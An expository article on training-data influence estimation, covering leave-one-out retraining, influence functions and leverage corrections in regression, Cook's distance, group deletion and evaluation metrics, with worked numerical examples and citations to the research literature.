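# The cost of estimating training-data influence in linear models, decision trees and deep networks

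## What training-data influence is and how its cost is counted

Training-data influence is the effect of a training example on what a trained model does. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Influence analysis starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the examples that led to it. Researchers also call the field data attribution or data valuation. They use it to find mislabelled or malicious training examples, to pick better training data, and to work out where a language model got a false claim.

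The idea of training-data influence comes from statistics, where people wanted to know how far one bad measurement could pull a fitted line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), traces the simplest measure to Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. The definition of influence is the same for linear models, decision trees and deep networks, but the computation needed to evaluate it differs. In linear regression, the effect of deleting a point has an exact formula that needs no refitting. In decision trees, the effect takes little computation if the tree's splits are held fixed. Deep networks have no comparable shortcut, so people either retrain many times or settle for an estimate of uncertain accuracy.

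### Parameters, loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line has two, its slope and intercept, while GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for every input. Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and value. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3.

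The gradient is the slope of the loss as the parameters change, with one entry per parameter. For the average loss here it is 2(θ − 3), which is zero at θ = 3, so training has converged. The gradients for the individual examples are not zero at that point, but they sum to zero. The loss on the value 6 has gradient −6, so raising θ would reduce it, while the losses on 1 and 2 have gradients +4 and +2, so lowering θ would reduce them.

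The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, and here it is the single number 2. Removing an example with a given gradient shifts the minimum of the loss less when the curvature is higher. Dividing the gradient of −6 by the curvature 2, and then by the 3 examples, gives −1 as an estimate of how far θ moves when the value 6 leaves the training set. The true movement is −1.5, since θ goes from 3 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

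That calculation is an influence function, a first-order estimate from gradients and the inverse Hessian. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general derivation. The estimate is inaccurate here because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 3,000 examples, the same formula would be off by about one part in 3,000. The difficulty for large models is the size of the Hessian, which has p² entries for a model with p parameters, or about 15 quadrillion for GPT-2 small.

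### Leave-one-out influence and its sign

The standard definition compares two models. Train one on all the data and call its parameters θ. Train another on everything except example i and call its parameters θ₋ᵢ. The leave-one-out influence of example i on a query q is then

influence(i, q) = loss(q; θ₋ᵢ) − loss(q; θ).

A query is the example or output whose behaviour one wants to trace. A training example has positive influence if including it lowers the loss on the query, and negative influence if including it raises the loss. For a query whose true value is 2, the full toy model predicts 3, giving a loss of 1. Without the value 6, the prediction is 1.5 and the loss is 0.25, so that example's influence is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Without the value 1, the prediction is 4 and the loss is 4, so that example's influence is 4 − 1 = +3.

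Positive influence is not necessarily good. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the label attached to a query need not be the true one. If an investigator pairs a question with a model's wrong answer, the training examples with high positive influence are the ones that made the mistake more likely.

Sign conventions also differ between papers. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract in the opposite order, full model minus retrained model, so a helpful example gets a negative score if the quantity measured is a loss. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, also subtract in this order but measure the probability of a correct prediction, so helpful examples get positive scores. Comparing scores from two papers therefore requires checking both the order of subtraction and the quantity measured.

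### Groups and random seeds

Leave-one-out influence concerns one training example and one query. Group influence is the effect of removing a set of training examples together, which can differ from the sum of their individual effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that for related examples the joint effect is often larger than the sum. For instance, removing one near-duplicate has little effect because similar copies remain, but removing all of them can have a large effect. Most methods still estimate group influence by adding up individual scores.

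A more basic problem is that randomness in training leaves no single "model without example i". Training a deep network usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Different seeds give different models from the same data. *f-INE* (2025) reports inconsistent influence scores for a small digit classifier after a change in the order of just two training examples.

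One way to handle randomness in training is to average over seeds. Averaged influence is the expected loss without the example minus the expected loss with it. Feldman and Zhang define their measure this way, and it describes the training procedure rather than any one model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, object that people often want to know about a particular model. They split the error in any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method can reduce and a part that comes from the seed and that no fact about the data can explain. Fixing the seed, the data order and every other random choice removes the second part, so there is a definite answer to what this model would have done had its training data been different.

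Someone investigating a deployed model's odd output wants the fixed-seed answer, while someone choosing data for the next training run wants the average over seeds, because that run will have a different seed.

Averaging over training runs can also hide part of a training point's influence. In a small regression experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary widely between runs. They therefore propose comparing whole distributions of outcomes, for example by the change in variance.

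### Three kinds of cost

A method's upfront computation is the work it must do once, before it can answer any query. Its per-query computation is the work of scoring all training examples against one query. Its storage is the data that must stay on disk between the upfront computation and the queries. For Q queries, the total computation is the upfront computation plus Q times the per-query computation, so the best method for a single investigation can be a poor choice for a service that handles thousands of requests.

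Leave-one-out retraining involves a tradeoff between storage and the computation needed for each new query. With n training examples, it takes n + 1 trainings: one on the full data and one without each example. The runs are independent, so a large cluster could do them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If the analyst discards each model after measuring the query's loss, the method needs almost no storage, but a new query means retraining everything. If the analyst keeps every model, a new query needs only n + 1 forward passes, each of which runs a model once on an input with no training, but the analyst must store n + 1 full sets of parameters on disk.

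*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 small and 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text, a modest setup by current standards. A complete leave-one-out collection for this setup would contain 232,586 models of about half a gigabyte each, or about 115 terabytes in total, and every query would require a forward pass through each model.

Storing data also adds to query time, because the data has to be loaded from disk to the processor. Li and colleagues timed LoGRA, a method that stores a projected gradient (a gradient compressed to far fewer numbers) for every training example. Scoring 1,000 queries against the training examples, which were blocks of text, took 211 seconds, and loading the stored gradients accounted for 96% of that time.

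### Why randomness multiplies the bill

n + 1 trainings are enough only if the same data always yields the same model. Otherwise, each retraining gives the average effect plus noise, and the analyst has to average over several runs. If losses vary from run to run with standard deviation s, the mean of r runs has a standard error of s/√r. Reducing that error to σ takes r = s²/σ² runs per example, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

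Estimating the influence of all n examples in a training set with standard error σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs. For 50,000 examples, Feldman and Zhang calculate that a standard error below 0.1 requires millions of runs. An error of 0.1 is still coarse, since in their measure it equals ten percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Detecting an example that shifts that chance by one point would take well over 10,000 runs. Influence is harder to detect in larger datasets because each example affects the result less, while the noise from the random seed may not shrink. Deng and colleagues note that in modern datasets, a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original even after averaging.

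Careful design can reduce the noise in a leave-one-out test. Li and colleagues ran one on a cut-down training set of 1,024 text sequences, from which they picked 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with a single sequence missing. All runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, and the omitted sequence left a gap in its batch, so much of the noise should cancel when the full model's results are subtracted from the others'. The experiment still took 2,550 training runs, and covering all 1,024 sequences the same way would have taken 51,250.

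Reinforcement learning, where a system collects its own training data by acting, is harder still. Removing one early experience changes what the system does next and therefore which data it sees later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats that change as part of the effect to estimate. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal from a single example in this setting as extremely weak relative to the noise. Its experiment instead removes batches of 4,096 samples. It uses 100 batches and retrains 32 times for each, which makes 3,200 retrainings.

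If the question is about one particular model, fixing the seed removes the multiplier, so n + 1 runs are enough again. That many runs is still infeasible for a large model.

### What "tractable" can mean

Claims that influence is tractable for some kind of model often conflate three properties. Influence is exactly computable if a procedure calculates it as defined, without approximation. It is affordable if someone can pay for the computation on their own model and data. It is checkable if someone can retrain the model often enough to compare the estimates with the effects of actually removing training data.

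For linear regression on a dataset of ordinary size, influence can be computed exactly, in reasonable time, and checked by retraining. Leave-one-out retraining with a fixed seed is exact by definition, and Hammoudeh and Lowd count it among the few influence measures that take only polynomial time, but it takes too much computation for a large language model. Li and colleagues were able to score 3.8 million training examples against queries to a model with 70 billion parameters, but the scores were approximate, and testing them by repeatedly retraining such a model would take too much computation.

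An influence method can also be exact for a model other than the one being studied. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method that uses a nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in (a surrogate) for a deep network and computes the classifier's leave-one-out influence exactly, in time proportional to n log n. How well the results carry over to the network has to be tested empirically.

Direct evidence of how accurate influence estimates are comes from models small enough to retrain hundreds of times, but much of the demand for estimates that need little compute is for models far too large to retrain that often.

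### How researchers check an estimate

The most direct way to check influence estimates is to remove some training examples, retrain, and correlate the measured effects with the estimated ones. In their 2,550-run experiment, Li and colleagues found average rank correlations of 0.36 for LoGRA and 0.40 for their own method, LoRIF. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, so the estimates do carry information about single removals but get much of the ordering wrong. A correlation may also be low because the estimates measure something else. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work showing that influence functions in deep networks can track a somewhat different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, one that remains meaningful when the two disagree.

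Remove-and-retrain tests measure the influence of groups of examples. The experimenter deletes the examples with the highest scores for a query, retrains, and checks whether the model gets worse on that query. When Li and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 1% of the full Wikipedia set, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.9 with LoRIF's ranking and 2.8 with LoGRA's. Deleting the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.7 and 0.6, respectively. Both rankings clearly separate helpful examples from harmful ones, but the test covered ten queries, and part of each change comes from training for less time on the smaller dataset.

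The most common yardstick is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (half the data, for instance).
2. Retrain on each subset and record the model's output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset.
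4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, then average over queries.

When the output is a loss, the comparison uses the negative of the loss, because positive influence lowers the loss. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a training set of any size, which is far fewer than n + 1 when n is large.

The score depends only on order, so a method whose numbers are all ten times too large can still get a perfect 1. It also tests sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example in which predicting each subset's outcome directly ranks the subsets perfectly, an advantage that evaluating only the individual scores cannot detect.

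Seeds distort it as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging R runs per subset still understates the correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula is for ordinary correlation; rank correlation shrinks in a similar way.) They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-matching task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small. With the usual five runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is 0.50 would come out at about 0.39 on the image task and 0.49 on the BERT task. Raw scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and a low one may say more about the noise in training than about the method. Vary and colleagues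 estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Their reference data for the image classifier alone took 12,000 trainings.

For models that nobody can retrain even a hundred times, researchers fall back on retrieval tests. They plant or identify a fact in the training data, ask the model about it, and check whether the influence method ranks the source highly. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for data attribution, supplies synthetic facts for this purpose and reports two figures. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first correct source, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. Recall at k is the share of known sources that appear among the top k results.

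Searching for training examples that resemble a query takes little compute, but resemblance is different from influence. Li and colleagues compared LoGRA with a method that retrieves the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the query's. A language model acting as judge rated the similar examples as more relevant, 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But LoGRA's examples scored higher on a tail-patch test, 0.546 against 0.144. This test trains the finished model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measures how much more likely the query's target becomes. It is still a proxy for influence, because the effect of training a finished model on an example again may differ from the effect of leaving that example out of the original training.

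## Removing training points from a linear model

The formula for deleting a point from a least-squares regression is exact, so it gives a standard for judging the approximations that other models need.

Each training point has an outcome yᵢ and a column xᵢ of p input numbers. The model's prediction is xᵢᵀθ, the sum of the inputs after multiplying each one by its parameter. The residual, eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ, is the gap between outcome and prediction, and fitting means choosing the θ that makes the sum of squared residuals smallest. Stack the inputs of all n points as the rows of a matrix X, and the outcomes as a column y. The best θ then solves

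XᵀXθ = Xᵀy.

### Deriving the deletion formula

Deleting point i takes xᵢxᵢᵀ out of the matrix XᵀX and xᵢyᵢ out of the column Xᵀy. The new parameters, θ₋ᵢ, therefore solve

(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ₋ᵢ = Xᵀy − xᵢyᵢ.

Now put the old parameters in the same place. Since XᵀXθ equals Xᵀy, and xᵢᵀθ equals yᵢ − eᵢ,

(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ = Xᵀy − xᵢyᵢ + xᵢeᵢ.

Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves

(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(θ − θ₋ᵢ) = xᵢeᵢ.

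Solving this seems to require a new matrix inverse for every point, but a quantity called leverage removes the need. The leverage of point i is hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. Multiplying XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ by the column (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ gives (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, so the solution is that column times eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ):

θ₋ᵢ = θ − (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

A single inverse, (XᵀX)⁻¹, serves for all n deletions.

The leverage hᵢ of point i is a number between 0 and 1, equal to how much the point's fitted value rises when its outcome yᵢ rises by 1. It depends only on the inputs, so a point with unusual inputs has high leverage whatever its outcome. The n leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. If a point's leverage is exactly 1, the fit passes through that point, and the other points don't determine one of the parameters (or some combination of them). Deleting the point then leaves no unique fit, and the formula divides by zero.

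### A four-point example

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the effect of an outlier with a point at x = 5, y = 1.2 among data that otherwise follow y = 2x. A small version has the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (5, 1.2), and a line through the origin, so the slope is the only parameter. XᵀX is 1 + 4 + 9 + 25 = 39 and Xᵀy is 2 + 8 + 18 + 6 = 34, so the fitted slope is 34/39 ≈ 0.872, less than half the slope of 2 that fits the other three points.

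At the outlier the line predicts 4.359, so the residual is −3.159. The leverage is 25/39 = 0.641. Deleting the point gives

θ₋ᵢ = 0.872 + (5 × 3.159 / 39) / (1 − 0.641) = 0.872 + 1.128 = 2.

For a query at x = 4 whose true value is 8, the full model predicts 3.49, for a squared loss of 20.4, and the model without the outlier predicts 8, for a loss of 0. The outlier's influence on the query is the loss without it minus the loss with it, or 0 − 20.4 = −20.4.

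The line misses the good point (3, 6) by 3.385 and the outlier by only 3.159, because the outlier has pulled the line towards itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early methods treated the point with the largest absolute residual as the most likely outlier, which is correct if outliers come from a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. Here that rule would delete a good point. Dividing the outlier's residual by 1 − hᵢ corrects for the pull and gives −3.159/0.359 = −8.8, the error that the line of slope 2 makes at x = 5. The same division gives every point's prediction error under a model fitted without it, so leave-one-out cross-validation needs no refitting either.

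A single training point can shift a least-squares fit by an arbitrarily large amount. One remedy is to minimize the median of the squared residuals instead of their mean. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this fit tolerates contamination of up to half the data. However, it has no deletion formula comparable to the one for least squares.

### What exact deletion costs

Forming XᵀX takes about np² operations, inverting it takes about p³, and computing the n leverages takes about p² each, so the upfront total is about np² + p³. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives np³ operations for all single deletions. This estimate is looser than necessary because the leverage formula avoids repeating the matrix work for each point.

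For a new query with inputs x, multiplying (XᵀX)⁻¹ by x takes p² operations. Each training point then takes p operations to multiply the resulting row by xᵢ and scale by the stored value of eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). This gives the exact change in the prediction, from which the exact change in the loss follows. The method requires storing the training inputs, the p² entries of the inverse, and two numbers per point.

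With 10,000 points and p = 100 parameters, the upfront work takes a few hundred million operations, and each query adds about one million. Refitting the regression 10,000 times would take about a trillion operations. The p² and p³ terms are manageable at this size, but they make the computation infeasible for a network with millions of parameters.

### What the influence function leaves out

For the sum of squared residuals, the Hessian is 2XᵀX and the gradient of point i's loss is −2xᵢeᵢ. The influence function therefore predicts

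θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ − (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ,

which is the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. The error arises because the calculation uses the curvature of the full training loss, including the curvature that the deleted point itself supplied. For the outlier, the predicted slope is 1.277 instead of 2.

| Deleted point | Residual | Leverage | Exact new slope | Influence-function prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
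| (1, 2) | 1.128 | 0.026 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| (2, 4) | 2.256 | 0.103 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| (3, 6) | 3.385 | 0.231 | 0.533 | 0.611 |
| (5, 1.2) | −3.159 | 0.641 | 2.000 | 1.277 |

The earlier example of the mean of 1, 2 and 6 follows the same pattern. A mean is a regression on a constant, so each of the three values has leverage 1/3. Multiplying the estimated change of −1 by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 gives the true change of −1.5.

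If all points had similar leverage, the omission would shrink every score by a similar factor and leave the ranking unchanged. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) dispute the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. They give a small regression in which the most influential point has the highest leverage, but the influence function ranks another point first.

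Huang and colleagues give an extreme example. They drew 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope was nearly 1 with the added point and nearly −1 without it. Exact deletion found the outlier at once, but the influence function ranked an ordinary point higher, and deleting that point left the slope's sign unchanged. A sufficiently distant outlier forces the fitted line to pass very close to it, so its residual is tiny, and it also supplies nearly all the curvature of the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that its influence-function score tends to zero as it moves further out.

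### Cook's distance

Cook's distance, named after the statistician Dennis Cook, condenses the effect of deleting a point into one number:

Dᵢ = (θ − θ₋ᵢ)ᵀXᵀX(θ − θ₋ᵢ) / (ps²) = eᵢ²hᵢ / (ps²(1 − hᵢ)²),

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. The numerator in the first version is the sum, over all training points, of the squared change in the fitted value. Dividing by ps² makes the result free of units. Measuring the outcomes in cents instead of dollars multiplies the change in the parameters by 100 but leaves Cook's distance the same.

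In the example, deleting the outlier changes the slope by 1.128. The outlier's Cook's distance is 5.36, and the next largest is 0.48, for the point (3, 6). Cook's distance is never negative and doesn't depend on a query, so it can't be used to separate helpful examples from harmful ones. Analysts use it to screen for unusual points, and its second form needs only the residuals and leverages they already have.

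### Ridge and logistic regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, to the sum of squared residuals. The same derivation works with XᵀX + λI in place of XᵀX, where I is the identity matrix, so the deletion formula is still exact. With λ = 1, the slope in the four-point example is 34/40 = 0.85 and the outlier's leverage is 25/40. The formula gives a slope of 1.867 after deleting the outlier, and refitting without it gives the same value, 28/15.

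The result is exact only if the rest of the fitting procedure stays the same. If the software averages the loss over the n points before adding the penalty, removing a point changes the penalty's weight relative to each remaining point's loss. Removing the point might also change the λ chosen by cross-validation or the sample means used to rescale the inputs.

Logistic regression predicts a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, and the curvature of its loss varies with the parameters. Write πᵢ for the fitted probability that yᵢ is 1. Each point contributes πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian H, and its leverage becomes hᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the quadratic curve that matches the loss at the current parameters. One such step on the loss without point i gives

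θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ − H⁻¹xᵢ(yᵢ − πᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

The formula has the same form as for least squares, but the answer is approximate because deleting a point changes the other points' fitted probabilities and therefore the curvature of the loss. Further Newton steps would remove the error, but each would require computing a new Hessian.

A model fitted to ten coin tosses, five of them heads, has one parameter, the logarithm of the odds of heads, which is 0. Deleting one head and refitting changes it to ln(4/5) = −0.2231. The Newton step gives −0.2222, while the influence function, which again omits the division by 1 − hᵢ, gives −0.2000.

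According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 how accurate the single step is. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the step's error comes only from third and higher derivatives of the loss. Squared loss has none, so one step is exact in linear regression. The paper's bound on the error grows with the square of the number of points removed. It falls with the cube of the sum of λ and the smallest curvature in any direction, so strong regularisation makes the bound much smaller.

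### The 2017 check against retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions into wide use in machine learning and tested them first on logistic regression. Koh and Liang trained a ten-class model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked one test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, in either direction. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn and found that the actual change in loss closely matched the estimate.

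This is good evidence for single deletions in a model with some regularisation and seven times as many examples as parameters. The plot covers only one query, though Koh and Liang say the trend held more broadly. They used the influence function without the leverage correction, so the close match also suggests that few of the 500 images had high leverage.

The choice of loss can make influence estimates inaccurate even for a linear model. Koh and Liang also tested a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose hinge loss falls in a straight line to zero and then stays flat. The second derivative of this loss is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The Hessian therefore does not reflect how near a training point is to the corner, and the estimates greatly overstated the changes in loss. When Koh and Liang calculated influence from a slightly rounded version of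 the loss, without changing the trained model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

A case study in the same paper used such scores to trace a model's error to four training points. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 input features. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data. None of those 20 had returned, but three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Inspecting the model's parameters would not have revealed this, since 14 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking children.

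### When parameters rival examples in number

In an unpenalised regression with p parameters and n training points, the average leverage is p/n. The influence function omits a factor of 1/(1 − h) from the effect of deleting a point with leverage h. With 100 parameters and 10,000 points, the average leverage is 0.01 and the omission changes the estimate by about one percent. With 5,000 parameters and the same number of points, the average is 0.5 and the influence function typically understates the effect of a deletion by half. Regularisation lowers all the leverages, which is how people can fit models with more parameters than examples.

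Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a correction called the rescaled influence function. It replaces each point's influence-function estimate with the Newton step for deleting that point, then adds these steps to predict the effect of removing a group. In linear and logistic regression, this divides each estimate by 1 − hᵢ, which adds negligible computation. For deleting one point from a least-squares fit, it gives the exact formula.

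Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the rescaled estimates on logistic regressions over images, emails and sound recordings. A model that told dogs from fish had 2,048 parameters and only 1,800 training images, and an email model had 3,294 parameters and 4,137 training emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, sometimes at random and sometimes as clusters of similar points, and refitted the models. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On a set of film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, but differed more as Rubinstein and Hopkins discarded data. On the dog and fish images, they agreed only under strong regularisation.

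Theory supports this. For regressions on random, normally distributed inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that the sum of a group's rescaled scores stays close to the group's full Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√p. With 10,000 points (n) and 2,500 parameters (p), n/√p is 200 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only groups of up to about n/p² points, which here is less than one. A method can do better in practice than its guarantee.

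Even with the correction, errors remained on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews, and the experiments cover only logistic regression. The method still requires inverting the Hessian and still assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects.

### Removing a named group

If the data contain the outlier (5, 1.2) twice, the slope falls to 40/64 = 0.625. Deleting either copy alone raises the slope by 0.247, because the other copy still lowers it. Deleting both raises it by 1.375, back to 2. The two exact single-deletion effects sum to 0.494, little more than a third of the true group effect, and the influence function's two estimates sum to 0.301.

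Statisticians call this masking, because one outlier hides another. Before duplication, deleting the outlier moved the slope by 1.128. Afterwards, deleting one copy moves the slope only slightly more than deleting the good point (3, 6), which moves it by 0.225. The outlier's Cook's distance was 5.36 before duplication, and each copy's is 0.46. The influence function ranks (3, 6) as the most influential point. With a third copy of the outlier, exact single deletions also rank (3, 6) first.

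If the analyst already knows which group to delete, an exact formula is available. Let S be a group of k points, with inputs X_S and residuals e_S, and let M = X_S(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ. Then

θ₋S = θ − (XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ(I − M)⁻¹e_S.

The k-by-k matrix M has the points' leverages on its diagonal and their cross-leverages off the diagonal. A cross-leverage measures how strongly one point's outcome affects another point's fitted value. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derive an equivalent formula that includes a ridge penalty, using the same subtraction as for a single point. Once (XᵀX)⁻¹ is available, the amount of computation depends on the size of the group and the number of parameters, not on the size of the training set.

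For the doubled outlier, all four entries of M are 25/64 = 0.391. Each copy has residual −1.925. Multiplying the residuals by (I − M)⁻¹ changes each to −8.8, which is the residual from a line of slope 2 at that point. Removing both copies therefore changes the slope by 2 × 5 × 8.8/64 = 1.375.

The formula also shows what each approximation discards. Hu and colleagues note that (I − M)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + M + M² + …, and that the influence function keeps only I. Adding up exact single deletions keeps the diagonal of I − M and ignores the cross-leverages. Keeping I + M gives the second-order influence function, which Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. They report that it improves the correlation with true group effects in linear models. In the doubled example it predicts 0.536, which is better than 0.301 but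 still far too low, because the terms of the sum shrink slowly when a group holds most of the leverage.

Hu and colleagues show that deleting all c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. In the example that ratio is 5.57, and it grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage, ch, approaches 1. Even when deleting either of two points would raise a prediction, deleting both can raise it by less than deleting one alone if the cross-leverages and residuals have the right signs.

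### How well summed scores rank real groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested how much this matters on real data. On each of five datasets, they trained a regularised logistic regression and built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. To make the task hard for influence functions, they chose groups of related points, such as points with similar features or points with large influence on the same query. The summed estimates were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

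They couldn't fully explain this, and built artificial examples in which the estimated order is wrong or the estimate even has the wrong sign. Rubinstein and Hopkins offer a partial explanation. If most points need a similar correction factor, the influence function is wrong by a roughly constant multiple, which doesn't affect ranking. In their task of telling cats from dogs, however, groups chosen in different ways needed different corrections, and the influence function got the order wrong.

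Summed scores are therefore often adequate for comparing existing groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues used them to compare the crowdworkers who had written a dataset of sentence pairs. The most prolific worker had contributed 35,000 examples. The scores implied that these examples made the model worse overall, and retraining without them confirmed this.

### Searching for the most influential group

A harder problem is to find the group of k points whose removal changes a result the most. The exact formula makes each group quick to check, but there are too many groups to check them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that a dataset of 400 points has over a billion subsets of size four. At one second per analysis, trying them all would take more than 33 years. A faster check helps little, because each point added to the group size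 multiplies the number of possible groups. Robust regression, a closely related problem, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Broderick and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that the effects of removing individual points add up. After the original analysis, they compute each point's influence-function score for the result in question with one quick calculation, sort the scores, and take the top k points. They then rerun the analysis once without those points. The rerun gives an exact lower bound on the worst case, so if the conclusion flips, it is certainly fragile. If it doesn't, removing a different group might still flip it.

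They applied this to a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result with the opposite sign. The influence function predicted the effect of the single deletion almost perfectly because each household had very low leverage. The only input was whether a household was in the treatment group, so each household's leverage was one divided by the size of its group.

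Larger samples don't remove this kind of fragility. Each point's score shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size, but the number of points in 1% of the data grows in proportion to N, so their combined effect approaches a constant while standard errors keep shrinking. Broderick and colleagues show that, under their approximation, dropping a fraction α of the data can't reverse the sign of an estimate larger than √(α(1 − α)) × √N standard errors. For 1% of 16,500 households, that bound is 12.8 standard errors, far above the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Many results below the bound are robust anyway, and some that they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

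The additive shortcut fails when masking is strong. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right, which changed the fitted slope to 0.52. Deleting the cluster restores a slope of −0.99. The influence-function method selected a mixture of ordinary and cluster points as the ten most influential, and deleting them did not change the slope's sign. Adding up the exact effects of single deletions also failed, so more accurate individual scores don't solve the problem.

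A greedy method solved this problem by deleting the single most influential point, refitting, recalculating every score, and repeating until it had removed k points. As the cluster shrinks, the scores of its remaining points rise because fewer points are left to mask their influence. Greedy selection with exact deletion was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests on artificial and real data, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than some of the mathematical-programming methods they compared. In linear regression, it requires k rounds of the exact calculation, each of which takes little compute.

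Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, proving that one-pass selection can fail even with perfect individual scores and that recalculating after each removal fixes some of these failures. Recalculation also found more influential groups in a logistic regression and a small neural network. But this greedy method starts by removing the single most influential point and can't put it back, so it misses the best group if that group doesn't include the point. In a neural network, each round also requires retraining, usually several times to average out the effect of the random seed.

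Additive scores can also mislead when used to choose which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which small networks trained on the subsets with the best summed scores did worse than networks trained on random subsets. The poor results came from subsets that left out whole classes of images. Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodeling score, which tests sums of individual scores, because a method might do well on it by also assuming additivity rather than by measuring influence better.

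For one important case, an exact search now exists. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider the effect of deleting a group on a single regression coefficient. With one input and no intercept, the drop in the slope is

(sum of xᵢeᵢ over the group) / (sum of xᵢ² over the points that remain).

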